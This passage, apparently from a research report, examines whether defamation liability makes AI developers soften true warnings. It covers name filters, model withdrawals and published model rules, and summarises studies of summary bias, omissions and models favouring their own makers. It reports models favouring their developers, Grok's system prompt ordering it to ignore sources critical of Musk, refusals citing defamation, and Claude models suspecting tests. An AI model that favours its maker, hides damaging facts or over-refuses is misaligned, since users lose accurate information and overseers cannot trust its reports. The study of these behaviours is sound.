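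The agency had meanwhile released data to *Consumer Reports* without removing the manufacturers' names, apparently by accident. On 8 April the magazine linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths, including some of babies under three months. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers four days later. By January 2023 the agency had received reports of about 100 deaths in the product, at least eight of them after the recall. The design did not necessarily cause all of these deaths, but parents could have made a better decision if they had known about them earlier.

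*Consumer Reports* named the product and reported the number of deaths, even though it could have faced a libel suit and the agency could not. The magazine had records to support what it published, and its business is selling product warnings.

The agency acted more quickly over the Peloton Tread+, a treadmill that could pull children under its rear end. Peloton began receiving reports of such incidents in December 2018 but didn't notify the agency until 4 March 2021. By then it had more than 150 reports, including one of a child's death. On 17 April the agency told people with small children or pets to stop using the machine, citing 39 incidents. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading". On 5 May it agreed to recall about 125,000 treadmills and apologised for its initial response. It later agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million, mainly for failing to report the hazard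 immediately.

Section 6(b) can explain at most part of the six weeks between Peloton's report and the agency's warning. Peloton was responsible for the earlier delay of more than two years, and it paid a penalty for not reporting the hazard sooner. Employers who write references and developers whose models describe other people's hotels rarely face a similar penalty for failing to mention a danger.

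Critics of section 6(b) have tried to change it. In 2008 Congress cut the standard notice period from 30 days to 15. A 2021 bill, the Sunshine in Product Safety Act, would have repealed the restrictions on naming companies, but it didn't pass. The agency proposed changes to its disclosure rules in 2023.

### British newspapers and science writers

For *Libel and the Media* (1997), Eric Barendt and colleagues interviewed editors, journalists and lawyers across the British media. Some described stories they had cut or reworded on legal advice. Others said journalists avoided certain subjects and people from the start because they expected trouble. National newspapers with their own lawyers coped better than regional papers and book publishers, which one lost case could ruin. A small AI company may likewise be more cautious than Google.

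Interviews can't show how many stories newspapers dropped for fear of a defamation suit, or how many of those stories were true. In 2004, Chris Dent and Andrew Kenyon tried to measure the law's effect by comparing more than 1,400 articles from Australian and American newspapers. American papers, which have stronger protection against defamation suits, printed defamatory allegations at nearly three times the Australian rate. The two countries' newspapers differ in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap. The extra American allegations presumably included false ones, so the comparison doesn't show how many true warnings Australian readers missed.

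Two British cases concerned possible dangers to patients. In April 2008 the science writer Simon Singh criticised the British Chiropractic Association in *The Guardian* for promoting "bogus" treatments for childhood conditions such as asthma and ear infections. The association sued Singh personally. A judge ruled in 2009 that Singh had stated as fact that the association was knowingly dishonest, which would have been very hard to prove. In April 2010 the Court of Appeal decided that he had expressed an opinion, and the association dropped the case. By then the dispute had lasted two years and cost Singh about £200,000, not all of which he could expect to recover.

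The cardiologist Peter Wilmshurst helped lead a trial of a heart implant made by the American company NMT Medical. In 2007 he told a medical journalist he was concerned about how the trial's results had been reported, including how often the implant had failed to close a hole in the heart. NMT sued him in England, and the litigation ended only when the company went out of business in 2011. Neither Singh nor Wilmshurst lost, but other scientists could see that speaking out had led to long and costly lawsuits.

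Their cases helped campaigners win the Defamation Act 2013, which introduced England's serious harm test, a new public interest defence and a privilege for peer-reviewed articles in scientific journals. The number of defamation claims in London's High Court fell from roughly 140 in 2013 to just over 110 in 2016, then rose to more than 300 in 2019. These figures are a poor measure of the chilling effect, because if the Act led publishers to print more accusations, the number of claims could rise even though each one had become harder to win.

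Most American states have taken a different approach with anti-SLAPP laws, which let courts quickly dismiss suits aimed at silencing speech on public issues. (SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation".) Under California's version, a plaintiff must show early on that the claim has a reasonable chance of success, and a defendant who gets it struck out can recover legal fees. This addresses the cost of defending a suit, which the immunity laws for references mostly did not. A researcher testing whether anti-SLAPP laws restore candour would have to compare what newspapers in the same state published about similar hazards before and after the law, which is much harder than counting early dismissals to show that defendants save money.

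### What carries over to AI developers

Employers talk freely inside their own companies but not to outsiders. This supports the economic prediction that models will be more forthright where a warning earns the developer money. Immunity from defamation claims would reduce the legal risk of giving a warning, but it wouldn't make the warning profitable. The result could be worse for developers than it was for employers. If developers had no legal reason to prevent false accusations, their models might make more of them while still leaving out warnings that advertisers or hotels dislike.

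The history of job references also suggests that one dramatic verdict can change an industry more than the average cost of its lawsuits would justify. AI developers have not yet faced such a verdict, so if liability already leads them to soften their models' warnings, they must be responding to legal fees, settlements and their lawyers' predictions. A large award to Wolf River, the solar company suing Google, would let researchers test whether a verdict has this effect on AI. They could compare how models describe matched sets of businesses before and after the verdict, and check whether descriptions of hazards that have no owner, such as dangerous beaches, change in the same way.

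People who can't safely make an accusation often find another way to convey it. Among human resources professionals who asked former employers whether they would rehire someone, nearly a quarter always got an adequate answer, and a "no" can be a warning without details. Verkerke observes that a recruiter can also decline to recommend a worker without saying anything about him. An AI assistant could likewise leave the contaminated hotel off its list of suggestions. This would protect travellers who ask where to stay, but not someone who asks about that hotel by name. It could also harm an innocent hotel, whose owners would never learn why it was left off.

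When an employer confirms only dates and a job title, the hiring manager knows that she has learned nothing about the applicant's character, and she can call someone else. Some managers treat "no comment" as bad news, which is unfair to good workers whose former employers say nothing about anyone. An AI assistant that writes three pleasant paragraphs about a hotel gives the traveller no sign that anything is missing. Its answer is closer to the letters about Gadams, because the praise makes further questions seem unnecessary.

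## What AI developers have done after complaints and lawsuits

Developers have responded to complaints about false accusations by blocking a person's name, withdrawing a model from a product, correcting a particular answer, or promising to improve the model. Blocking and withdrawal don't change the model itself. Retraining the model to improve it is the only response that could make it more likely to understate hazards in general, and it is also the hardest for outsiders to see.

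### Blocking a name

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT returned an error whenever a conversation included the name "David Mayer", and they soon found other names that did the same. Reporters at 404 Media got the error by typing a blocked name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the error to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. The same names did not cause the error in OpenAI's tools for software developers, which suggests that the company had added a filter to ChatGPT without changing the model.

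The first name on the list was probably Brian Hood, the Australian mayor who threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT called him a convicted criminal. According to Ars Technica, the dispute ended that April when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements before Hood's 28-day deadline. About a month after his threat, a reader of the technology blog Techdirt noticed that ChatGPT failed when given his name. Hood's case is the best public evidence that a threatened defamation suit changed an AI product.

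The other names fit that explanation less well:

| Person | Known complaint | Did ChatGPT block the name? |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened a defamation suit | Yes |
| Jonathan Turley, US law professor | Wrote about a false accusation of sexual harassment, but did not sue | Yes |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection expert | Used data protection law to request deletion | Yes |
| Alexander Hanff, privacy advocate | Asked OpenAI to erase his data after ChatGPT described him as dead | Yes, by his account |
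| Jonathan Zittrain, US law professor | None | Yes |
| David Faber, US television journalist | None known | Yes |
| David Mayer, a name many people share | None known | Yes, until early December 2024 |
| Mark Walters, US radio host | Sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023 | No |

Walters was already suing OpenAI but was not on the list, which suggests that OpenAI did not block people because they might sue. Scorza and Hanff relied on data protection law, not defamation law. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, so a name could apparently get onto the list without anyone deciding that the person was a legal risk.

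Journalists disagree about how much the list proves. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* accuses Ars Technica of presenting speculation as knowledge. The Ars reporter, Benj Edwards, replied in the comments that the filter dated from the settlement with Hood, and that OpenAI had never disputed his reporting. But OpenAI had not answered his questions about the names either, so its failure to dispute the reporting doesn't confirm it. Legal complaints of some kind probably explain why Hood, Scorza and Hanff are on the list, but only Hood's case points clearly to defamation law.

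The filter blocked far more than false accusations. ChatGPT could no longer tell users that Hood had helped to expose a bribery scandal. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. It also warned that someone could add a blocked name to a web page to keep ChatGPT from reading it. In principle, a hotel owner could have posted a review under a blocked name to stop ChatGPT from reading a page of complaints. The filter did have one advantage over a softened answer, because users could tell from the error message that they needed to look elsewhere.

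OpenAI unblocked Mayer's name within days of the publicity. Turley (2024) wrote in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that his name had produced errors for more than a year, and he told 404 Media that the company had never contacted him. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked ChatGPT "Who is Jonathan Turley?" in April 2025 and still received the error. The group accused OpenAI of political censorship because ChatGPT readily praised one of Turley's opponents. Political favouritism is a poor explanation, since the blocked names also included Zittrain, an Australian mayor and an Italian data protection expert. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since that test, and it is unclear whether any of the names are still blocked.

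### Withdrawing a model

Gemma is a family of Google models that anyone can download and run. At a hearing in October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee questioned a Google representative about Gemma's false accusations against Robby Starbuck, an activist who had just sued the company. Blackburn then learned that Gemma had also produced false accusations against her, and she quoted one in a letter to Google. When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma had answered that Blackburn pressured a state trooper to get prescription drugs for her.

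Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*, reports that Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, within hours of Blackburn publishing her letter, and was vague about its reasons. Given the timing, the letter very likely prompted the removal. But Google may worry more about a senator's power to hold hearings and write legislation than about a libel claim from one public figure. Starbuck's lawsuit was also only days old, so nobody outside the company can tell how much legal and political pressure each contributed to the decision.

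The withdrawal didn't change the model. According to a press release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, Google replied that such errors were unavoidable and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was sufficient. Blackburn objected that developers had already built Gemma into hundreds of other applications. She also reported that Gemini, Google's flagship model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and argued that Google therefore knew how to prevent the problem. She may be right, but Gemini is also a much larger model with more information about real people, so its better answer may not come from a special safeguard. Either way, Google had a product that could answer the question accurately without refusing.

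Users lost little true information, because those who could no longer open Gemma in AI Studio could use Gemini, which was more accurate. The restriction also did not last for the model family. The Next Web (2026) reports that Google launched Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 with two versions available in AI Studio, and that the family had passed 400 million downloads by then.

### Correcting an answer

The Munich publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026 about the AI Overview that linked their client to subscription traps. According to the judgment of Munich Regional Court I, Google replied the same day that it could not process a complaint sent to that address, and referred them to an online form. They submitted the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, searches for the publisher's name with "scam" had begun to produce different overviews, some of which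 included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the "dubious" firm.

Google told the court that the original text had disappeared after a machine-learning revision, and cited this as proof that it had met its duty of care. The complaint is therefore a plausible cause of the change. "Machine learning" could equally mean that Google retrained a model or that an automated system reprocessed the same web pages and produced a better summary. Overviews vary from one search to the next anyway. Google made no binding promise to keep the false text from returning.

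After Google removed the false link, the new overviews still called another company dubious, which counts against the idea that legal complaints always suppress true warnings. It is less clear what happened to the milder criticism, because the judgment does not record whether the new overviews mentioned the complaints from the publisher's customers that Google had shown the court.

### Meta's settlement with Robby Starbuck

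Before he sued Google, Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over its assistant's false claim that he had taken part in the Capitol riot. According to his complaint, he had alerted Meta in August 2024. Meta first blocked its assistant from answering written questions about him, but the voice version kept repeating the accusation. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised publicly and admitted that the fix had not addressed the underlying problem.

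Meta and Starbuck settled in August 2025 and said in a joint statement that he would work with the company to reduce ideological and political bias in its AI and make invented answers less likely. Meta also credited its talks with him for progress it had already made. This is the most direct public link between a defamation suit and a promise to change how a model behaves, but neither side described any change to the training or published before-and-after results.

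The settlement's two aims could also affect true warnings differently. Reducing invented answers would reduce false accusations without removing accurate information. "Bias" is harder to define, and a developer could reduce complaints about it by making its model soften criticism of conservative activists, or of political figures generally, even when that criticism is well documented. To check for this, a tester would need to compare how Meta's models from before and after the settlement describe proven misconduct by people on both sides of politics.

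Other officials have put legal pressure on developers over statements that defamation law doesn't cover. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general relied on consumer protection law to demand explanations from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump poorly among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. Such a ranking is an opinion, so Trump could hardly have won a libel suit over it. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* notes that no leader of an AI lab publicly defended the company's right to free expression. If models do become less critical of politicians, fear of regulators may explain it better than fear of defamation suits.

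### Caution without a specific complaint

A developer can also make a model cautious before anyone complains. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce text from about 3,100 Wikipedia pages. One page described the "Weinstein effect" and listed people accused of sexual harassment or assault. GPT-5 declined to reproduce it because the allegations "could be defamatory", and offered a neutral overview instead. Refusals that mentioned legal risk, including copyright and classified information as well as defamation, were far more common in GPT-5 than in its predecessor.

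The researchers used OpenAI's interface for software developers, where the name filters had no effect, so this caution probably came from the model's training. It is the closest thing to direct evidence that a developer has trained a model to avoid defamatory statements, including true ones, but it is weak evidence. Dai and colleagues warn that the reason a model gives for refusing may not be the real cause, and they found that models repeated many similar pages about public figures. Few users ask for a page word for word, and GPT-5 might well have answered an ordinary question about who had been accused.

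GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the requests and the older GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. Almost all of the difference came from refusals over the length of the text, which made up about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5% of GPT-5's. Without them, both models refused a little over 1% of the requests, so the overall rates are little evidence of a large move towards openness.

Dai and colleagues also show that the timing of a change can be misleading about its cause. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill allowing private lawsuits against people who distribute abortion pills. The researchers could only speculate about why the refusals began. OpenAI announced no policy change, and the refusals mentioned dangerous medical details, not the law.

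Some developers test for false accusations before they release a model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models from Switzerland, describes a test for "Private Person Defamation", in which testers tried to make the models invent lawsuits against real people or write false biographies of them. The models refused in the vast majority of cases. A model that refused every question about private individuals would also do very well on this test, even if some of those individuals had a public record of fraud. The developers also tested whether the models would warn users about harmful health advice. The models generally did, except in a language with little training data. Neither test covers real dangers from named people or businesses, so a model could pass both without ever warning users about a hotel with a contaminated kitchen.

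### What developers' written rules ask for

A developer's published rules show what it intends its models to do and give some idea of how it weighs legal risk against candour. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that its behaviour could cause the company. But Anthropic also says, in a passage quoted in *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), that it does not want Claude "to privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users".

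Suits by an accused hotel and by a poisoned guest would both harm Anthropic, and the provision on legal harm gives neither more weight. If suits over false accusations are more likely, a model that followed only this provision would tend to withhold warnings. Other parts of the constitution encourage disclosure. Anthropic treats selective framing that creates a false impression as a form of dishonesty, which would rule out answering a question about a hotel's safety by describing only its pool. It wants Claude to share relevant information by default, though other considerations can outweigh this. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should give basic safety information or refer them to emergency services, regardless of instructions from the business that deploys it. Most food poisoning is not life-threatening, so the hotel case would fall under the weaker default of sharing relevant information.

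OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", such as by concealing relevant facts or refusing to engage with controversial topics. OpenAI also wants the model to volunteer relevant information where appropriate, and to protect people's private details while still discussing the public roles of public figures. A model that ended the conversation whenever someone mentioned Jonathan Turley would be hard to reconcile with these rules. But the Model Spec covers the model's behavior, and the name filter was separate software, so a developer can follow its published rules for the model and still block true information from reaching users.

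Other companies' public statements are less detailed. In its guidelines for the Gemini app, Google aims to avoid factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, but it doesn't list reputation. Meta has described its efforts to reduce political bias. Finke and Casper, who tested whether models are lenient toward the companies that made them, found no public discussion of such conflicts of interest from Google or Meta.

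In August 2025, Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its AI assistant and reported that the company's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved them. The rules allowed the assistant to write an article falsely claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added a disclaimer that the claim was untrue. In this case at least, Meta's lawyers had considered the problem of false and damaging statements, and the company chose to require a disclaimer rather than have the assistant refuse.

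xAI describes its model Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then the company's head of engineering, confirmed the instruction and blamed an employee who had added it without approval, and xAI removed it. This was a written order to leave out damaging information about two named people, which is what the liability hypothesis predicts. But Musk owned xAI and was hardly going to sue it, so the likelier motive was loyalty.

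### Whether anyone has retrained a model to soften warnings

No public document shows that a developer has retrained a model to describe hazards more mildly for legal reasons. Google's "machine learning" revision in Munich made an answer more accurate, Meta has not explained what it changed after Starbuck's lawsuit, and OpenAI has not said why GPT-5 mentions defamation when it refuses a request.

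Cost may explain why developers have preferred filters for individual complaints. Binns and Edwards describe retraining a model without a person's data as effective but expensive. Machine unlearning, a cheaper technique, is meant to remove the influence of particular documents from a finished model, but it makes the model worse at other tasks. In one experiment they cite, most of this decline occurred while removing the first 0.8 million documents. For comparison, Google handled about three million requests to remove personal information from its search engine in five years. Researchers have also edited individual facts inside a model. This would suit a case like Hood's better than a block, but nobody knows whether it would work for everyone who might complain.

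Making a model milder in general avoids these difficulties. To remove one person from a model, a developer has to find everything the model has learned about him. To make the model less likely to criticise any business, the developer only has to tell its raters to prefer milder answers. That would take little effort and leave few traces outside the company. Developers rarely publish their instructions to raters, and American courts usually let companies withhold confidential discussions with their lawyers. The lack of documents is therefore weak evidence that no developer has done this.

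In the best-documented case of retraining after a lawsuit, the developer made its model more likely to warn people of danger, rather than less. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. That October, the company announced that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to update ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress more reliably and direct people to real-world help. It reported that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% to 80%. OpenAI had other reasons for the change, including public alarm and concern for its users. But it did not have to worry that a named party would sue because the new model warned too readily.

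## Experiments on whether models soften bad news

Researchers can test how a model handles bad news without knowing how its developer trained it. They give the model a critical review, a scandal or an uncertain prospect, then compare its answer with the source, with other models' answers, or with its own answer to a reworded question. The five teams with the most relevant results did not set out to test the liability hypothesis, so any conclusion about defamation law has to be inferred from which parties the models treat gently and whether those parties could sue.

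### Summaries of product reviews

An assistant that summarises hotel reviews can leave out a warning. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, most of them small, on a similar task, summarising Amazon reviews of electronics and transcripts of broadcast interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, 26.4% of summaries got a different label from the original.

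That figure counts changes in both directions. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks the changes down by type for four of the models. Adding up the types gives these totals:

| Model | Reviews made more favourable | Reviews made less favourable | Interviews made more favourable | Interviews made less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
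| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

Three of the models made reviews harsher about as often as they made them milder, and Phi-3-mini made them harsher more than twice as often as milder. The most common change was from positive to neutral. With interviews, all four models made the tone milder more often than harsher, mainly because they turned negative conversations into neutral summaries. The pattern looks more like a tendency to flatten strong opinions than a bias towards good news.

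The models could still have softened some negative reviews without it showing in the totals. Most Amazon reviews are positive, so the models probably had few negative ones to soften. A negative review may have been more likely to become milder than a positive one was to become harsher. Some of the changes may also be labelling errors. Alessa and colleagues told peer reviewers that GPT-4o-mini matched customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 reviews, but an error rate of 8% is not small compared with the changes in the table. They also agreed with a peer reviewer that they had not shown whether the models did any worse than human summarisers.

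A summary's tone doesn't reliably show whether it has left out a hazard. A summary can keep a glowing review's positive tone but omit the sentence about the battery catching fire, or soften a negative review to neutral and still mention the fire. Another of the team's measures may matter more for safety. In about 10% of cases, the summary resembled the first third of the text markedly more than the middle third. A model might therefore drop a hotel guest's warning that she was ill all night because it came after a paragraph praising the garden.

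Alessa and colleagues also tested whether softened summaries affect decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 participants read either original reviews or summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. Summaries also raised the price people were willing to pay by 4.5%.

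The researchers chose cases in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary, so the experiment shows how such a summary affects readers but gives little evidence of how often they encounter one. The paper describes people as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 60%. The participants spent no money of their own, but if travellers respond at all similarly, a summary that wrongly makes a hotel sound pleasant could send many more of them there.

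The team tried 18 ways of reducing these errors and found none that worked in all cases. One makes the model less likely to choose words associated with negative sentiment. It is meant to stop summaries from changing a text's tone, but in a hotel assistant it could have the same effect as the shortcut that worried Henderson and colleagues, since "vomiting" is a negative word.

### Estimates of how likely things are to go wrong

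A traveller might ask for a probability instead of a summary. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models from eight developers 60 short scenarios with uncertain outcomes. In one, the owner of a neighbourhood clothing store considers selling online. The researchers asked each model how likely the good outcome was and, separately, how likely the bad outcome was. Since exactly one of the two must happen, the answers should add up to 100%. The score, which they call Skew, measures by how much they don't:

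Skew = P(good) + P(bad) − 100.

For example, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing it. These add up to 92, so the score is −8, which Cho and Koshiyama call pessimistic. Across all scenarios, GPT-5.4 averaged +10.0, which they call optimistic. By this measure, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, including Meta's Llama 3.3 (+13.1) and Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 (+4.2). The two pessimistic models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). When a scenario stated the probability outright, every model repeated it correctly and the score was zero.

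The formula is seriously flawed as a measure of optimism because swapping the labels on the good and bad outcomes would leave every score unchanged. A model that gave the shop a 30% chance of success and a 90% chance of failure would score +20 and count as optimistic. A positive score means that the model overrates whichever outcome the question mentions.

Cho and Koshiyama published six models' average answers to each kind of question, from a smaller set of runs. The last column below averages P(good) and 100 − P(bad) to give a single estimate.

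| Model | Average P(good) | Average P(bad) | Skew | Combined chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

OptimismBench classifies Gemini Pro 3.1 as an optimist and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a pessimist, but Gemini's combined estimate is slightly more pessimistic than Claude's. The six combined estimates are within about five points of each other. The scenarios have no correct answers, so there is no way to tell which model is most accurate. OptimismBench is good evidence that models contradict themselves, but only weak evidence that most of them expect things to go well.

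The inconsistency could still mislead a traveller who asks GPT-5.4 about the hotel's food. She may get an overly reassuring answer if she asks how likely it is to be safe, and an overly alarming one if she asks how likely it is to make her ill. But the evidence in the question matters more than the wording. Replacing one unfavourable sentence in a scenario with a favourable one raised GPT-5.4's estimates by about 20 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by about 26.

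Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 open models before and after post-training. The score rose in all four Llama models, by 15 to 41 points, and fell in all five of Alibaba's Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points. It rose by 54 points in the one Gemma model and fell by 3 in the one model from the French company Mistral. The comparison is imperfect because models are bad at following instructions before post-training. At that stage, two of the Llama models gave a usable answer only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral model only 11%.

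Even so, the Llama and Qwen results are consistent enough to suggest that post-training can raise or lower this score. Cho and Koshiyama suspect that Meta rewarded helpfulness more heavily while Alibaba put more weight on truthfulness, but they haven't tested this. None of the 60 scenarios names a real person or company, so nobody could have sued over any of the answers.

### Refusals and omissions about politicians

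Politicians are named parties with reputations to protect. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models in six languages. Each prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. Most of the models date from 2024, so the results are better evidence about how developers behaved then than about today's products.

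The models refused in 3.3% of cases. Among Western models, Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often, particularly about people born in the United States and other developed countries. In many of these cases, Google's software returned an error instead of an answer, much as ChatGPT did with blocked names. Gemini refused far less often with the optional filters off. However, the researchers list a different model version for each setting, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

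Omissions are harder to measure, because somebody has to decide what an answer should contain. Noels and colleagues used agreement among the models as the standard. Another model checked whether each answer accused the person of crimes such as genocide or of harming human rights, and whether it included various kinds of praise. The researchers counted an omission when a model left out an accusation that at least 80% of the models mentioned. The models agreed on an accusation of some crime for 310 people from developed countries other than the United States, and GPT-4o left out such an accusation for 9% of them.

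Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan and Yandex's YandexGPT tended to omit the most. They also wrote shorter answers on average, and short answers leave out praise as well as accusations. To tell whether a model softens bad news or is just brief, a researcher would have to compare how often each model omits accusations and how often it omits praise in answers of equal length.

The method also can't detect an accusation that most models leave out. If several developers had trained their models to avoid the same subject, the models would not reach 80% agreement, and the researchers would count no omissions.

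### Bad news about a model's own developer

Finke and Casper tested whether models are lenient towards their own makers. They used 21 models, three from each of seven companies, and 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of those companies. Most of the stories came from *The New York Times* or from links on Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers inserted the stories into 25 question templates, which included requests for a summary and questions about whether the author was trustworthy, whether the reader should boycott the company, and how the story reflected on its chief executive. Judge models then graded how favourable each answer was to the company on a scale from 1 to 5.

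A simple average of these grades would be misleading, because some companies have worse scandals than others and some models are milder about everyone. Finke and Casper therefore treated each grade as a sum:

grade = overall average + model + story + judge + template + partiality + random error.

The "model" term measures how mild a model is across all the stories, and the "story" term measures how mildly all the models treat one story. The other two terms account for lenient judges and for questions that invite kind answers. Partiality is the extra favour a model shows when it and the story belong to the same company, beyond what these four terms explain.

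As an invented example, suppose grades run from 0 to 1, and company A's models give an average grade of 0.60 to stories about A and 0.50 to stories about other companies. If other companies' models also grade A's stories 0.04 higher than the rest, that difference is probably because A's scandals are less serious. Subtracting 0.04 from the gap of 0.10 leaves a partiality of 0.06.

| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
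|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

A partiality of 1 would mean that a company's models always gave it the most favourable answer possible and gave everyone else the least favourable. On the judges' five-point scale, xAI's result corresponds to about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's to about 0.14. The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, because gaps that large almost never appeared when the researchers shuffled the unexplained part of the grades a million times.

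One of the most extreme answers came from Grok 4.3, xAI's newest model in the test, in response to a story about Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on Israel and Gaza. When asked how a user should respond, Grok recommended "No changes needed" and counted xAI's quick fix in the company's favour. A user who saw only this answer could not tell whether Grok would have been as forgiving of OpenAI. OpenAI's small average effect would be even harder to notice in a single conversation.

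Among the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest models were the least partial. This could be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test. The two newer Claude models sometimes suggested that the user was testing them with a fabricated story. A keyword search found doubts about a story's authenticity in 22% of the Claude models' answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. Ignorance of recent events doesn't seem to explain the results, which barely changed when Finke and Casper adjusted for the date each model's training data ended.

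Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested the same tendency by changing only a name. In one experiment, a user says she is thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. The answer shouldn't depend much on which company she names, but Claude models gave lower probabilities when she named Anthropic than when she named a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when she named Google.

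Claude models also favoured Anthropic when a user with a job offer asked for research on whether having an interesting job matters. They made the research sound more supportive of leaving the current job if the offer came from Anthropic. But the GPT models were not neutral in every test. OpenAI's coding agent graded answers that were all written by a single model but labelled as either GPT-4o's or an old Claude model's. In one of two datasets, it gave higher marks to the answers labelled as GPT-4o's. Betley and colleagues warn against using their tests to rank companies, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude models.

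Their results for Claude and Gemini agree with Finke and Casper's. This makes it less likely that either set of results comes from an odd choice of news stories or biased judges.

### Whether these patterns point to liability

The models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI are gentler towards their own developers than towards outsiders. If fear of defamation suits were the main reason for gentle answers, the reverse should be true, because a developer has no reason to fear a suit from itself.

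This counts against liability as the main influence on how those models discuss AI companies, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Let L be how much a model favours its maker, and F how much it favours outsiders because they might sue. Finke and Casper's partiality score measures L − F. xAI's score of 0.148 could mean that L is 0.148 and F is zero, or that L is 0.198 and F is 0.05. Google's score near zero could mean that its models have neither tendency, or that the two cancel out.

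Google is a useful case because it has faced more of the known defamation suits over AI output than any other developer. If those suits had made its newer models gentler towards outsiders, its partiality score should have fallen. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google released before Starbuck or Keene sued, scored −0.009, and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.000. The score rose, contrary to the liability hypothesis, but the difference is well within the margin of error. With only two models, this comparison could easily have missed a small effect.

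The loyalty experiment is a weak test of liability in other ways too. The models usually had a published article to work from, so they could discuss the accusation without inventing anything. A large AI company is also unlikely to sue a competitor over a chatbot's summary of the news. Because the outsiders in the experiment were the developer's business rivals, a high score could partly reflect harshness towards competitors, which a developer might welcome for commercial reasons. The experiment therefore reveals little about how GPT models would treat a business that doesn't compete with OpenAI, such as a hotel.

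The most important gap in the partiality score is that it does not measure softness towards everyone. If a developer responded to legal risk by training its model to prefer milder answers in general, the model would become milder about its maker and outsiders alike. The "model" term in the equation would absorb the change, leaving the partiality score the same. General mildness is also easy to train, so the test could miss the response that a cautious developer is most likely to choose.

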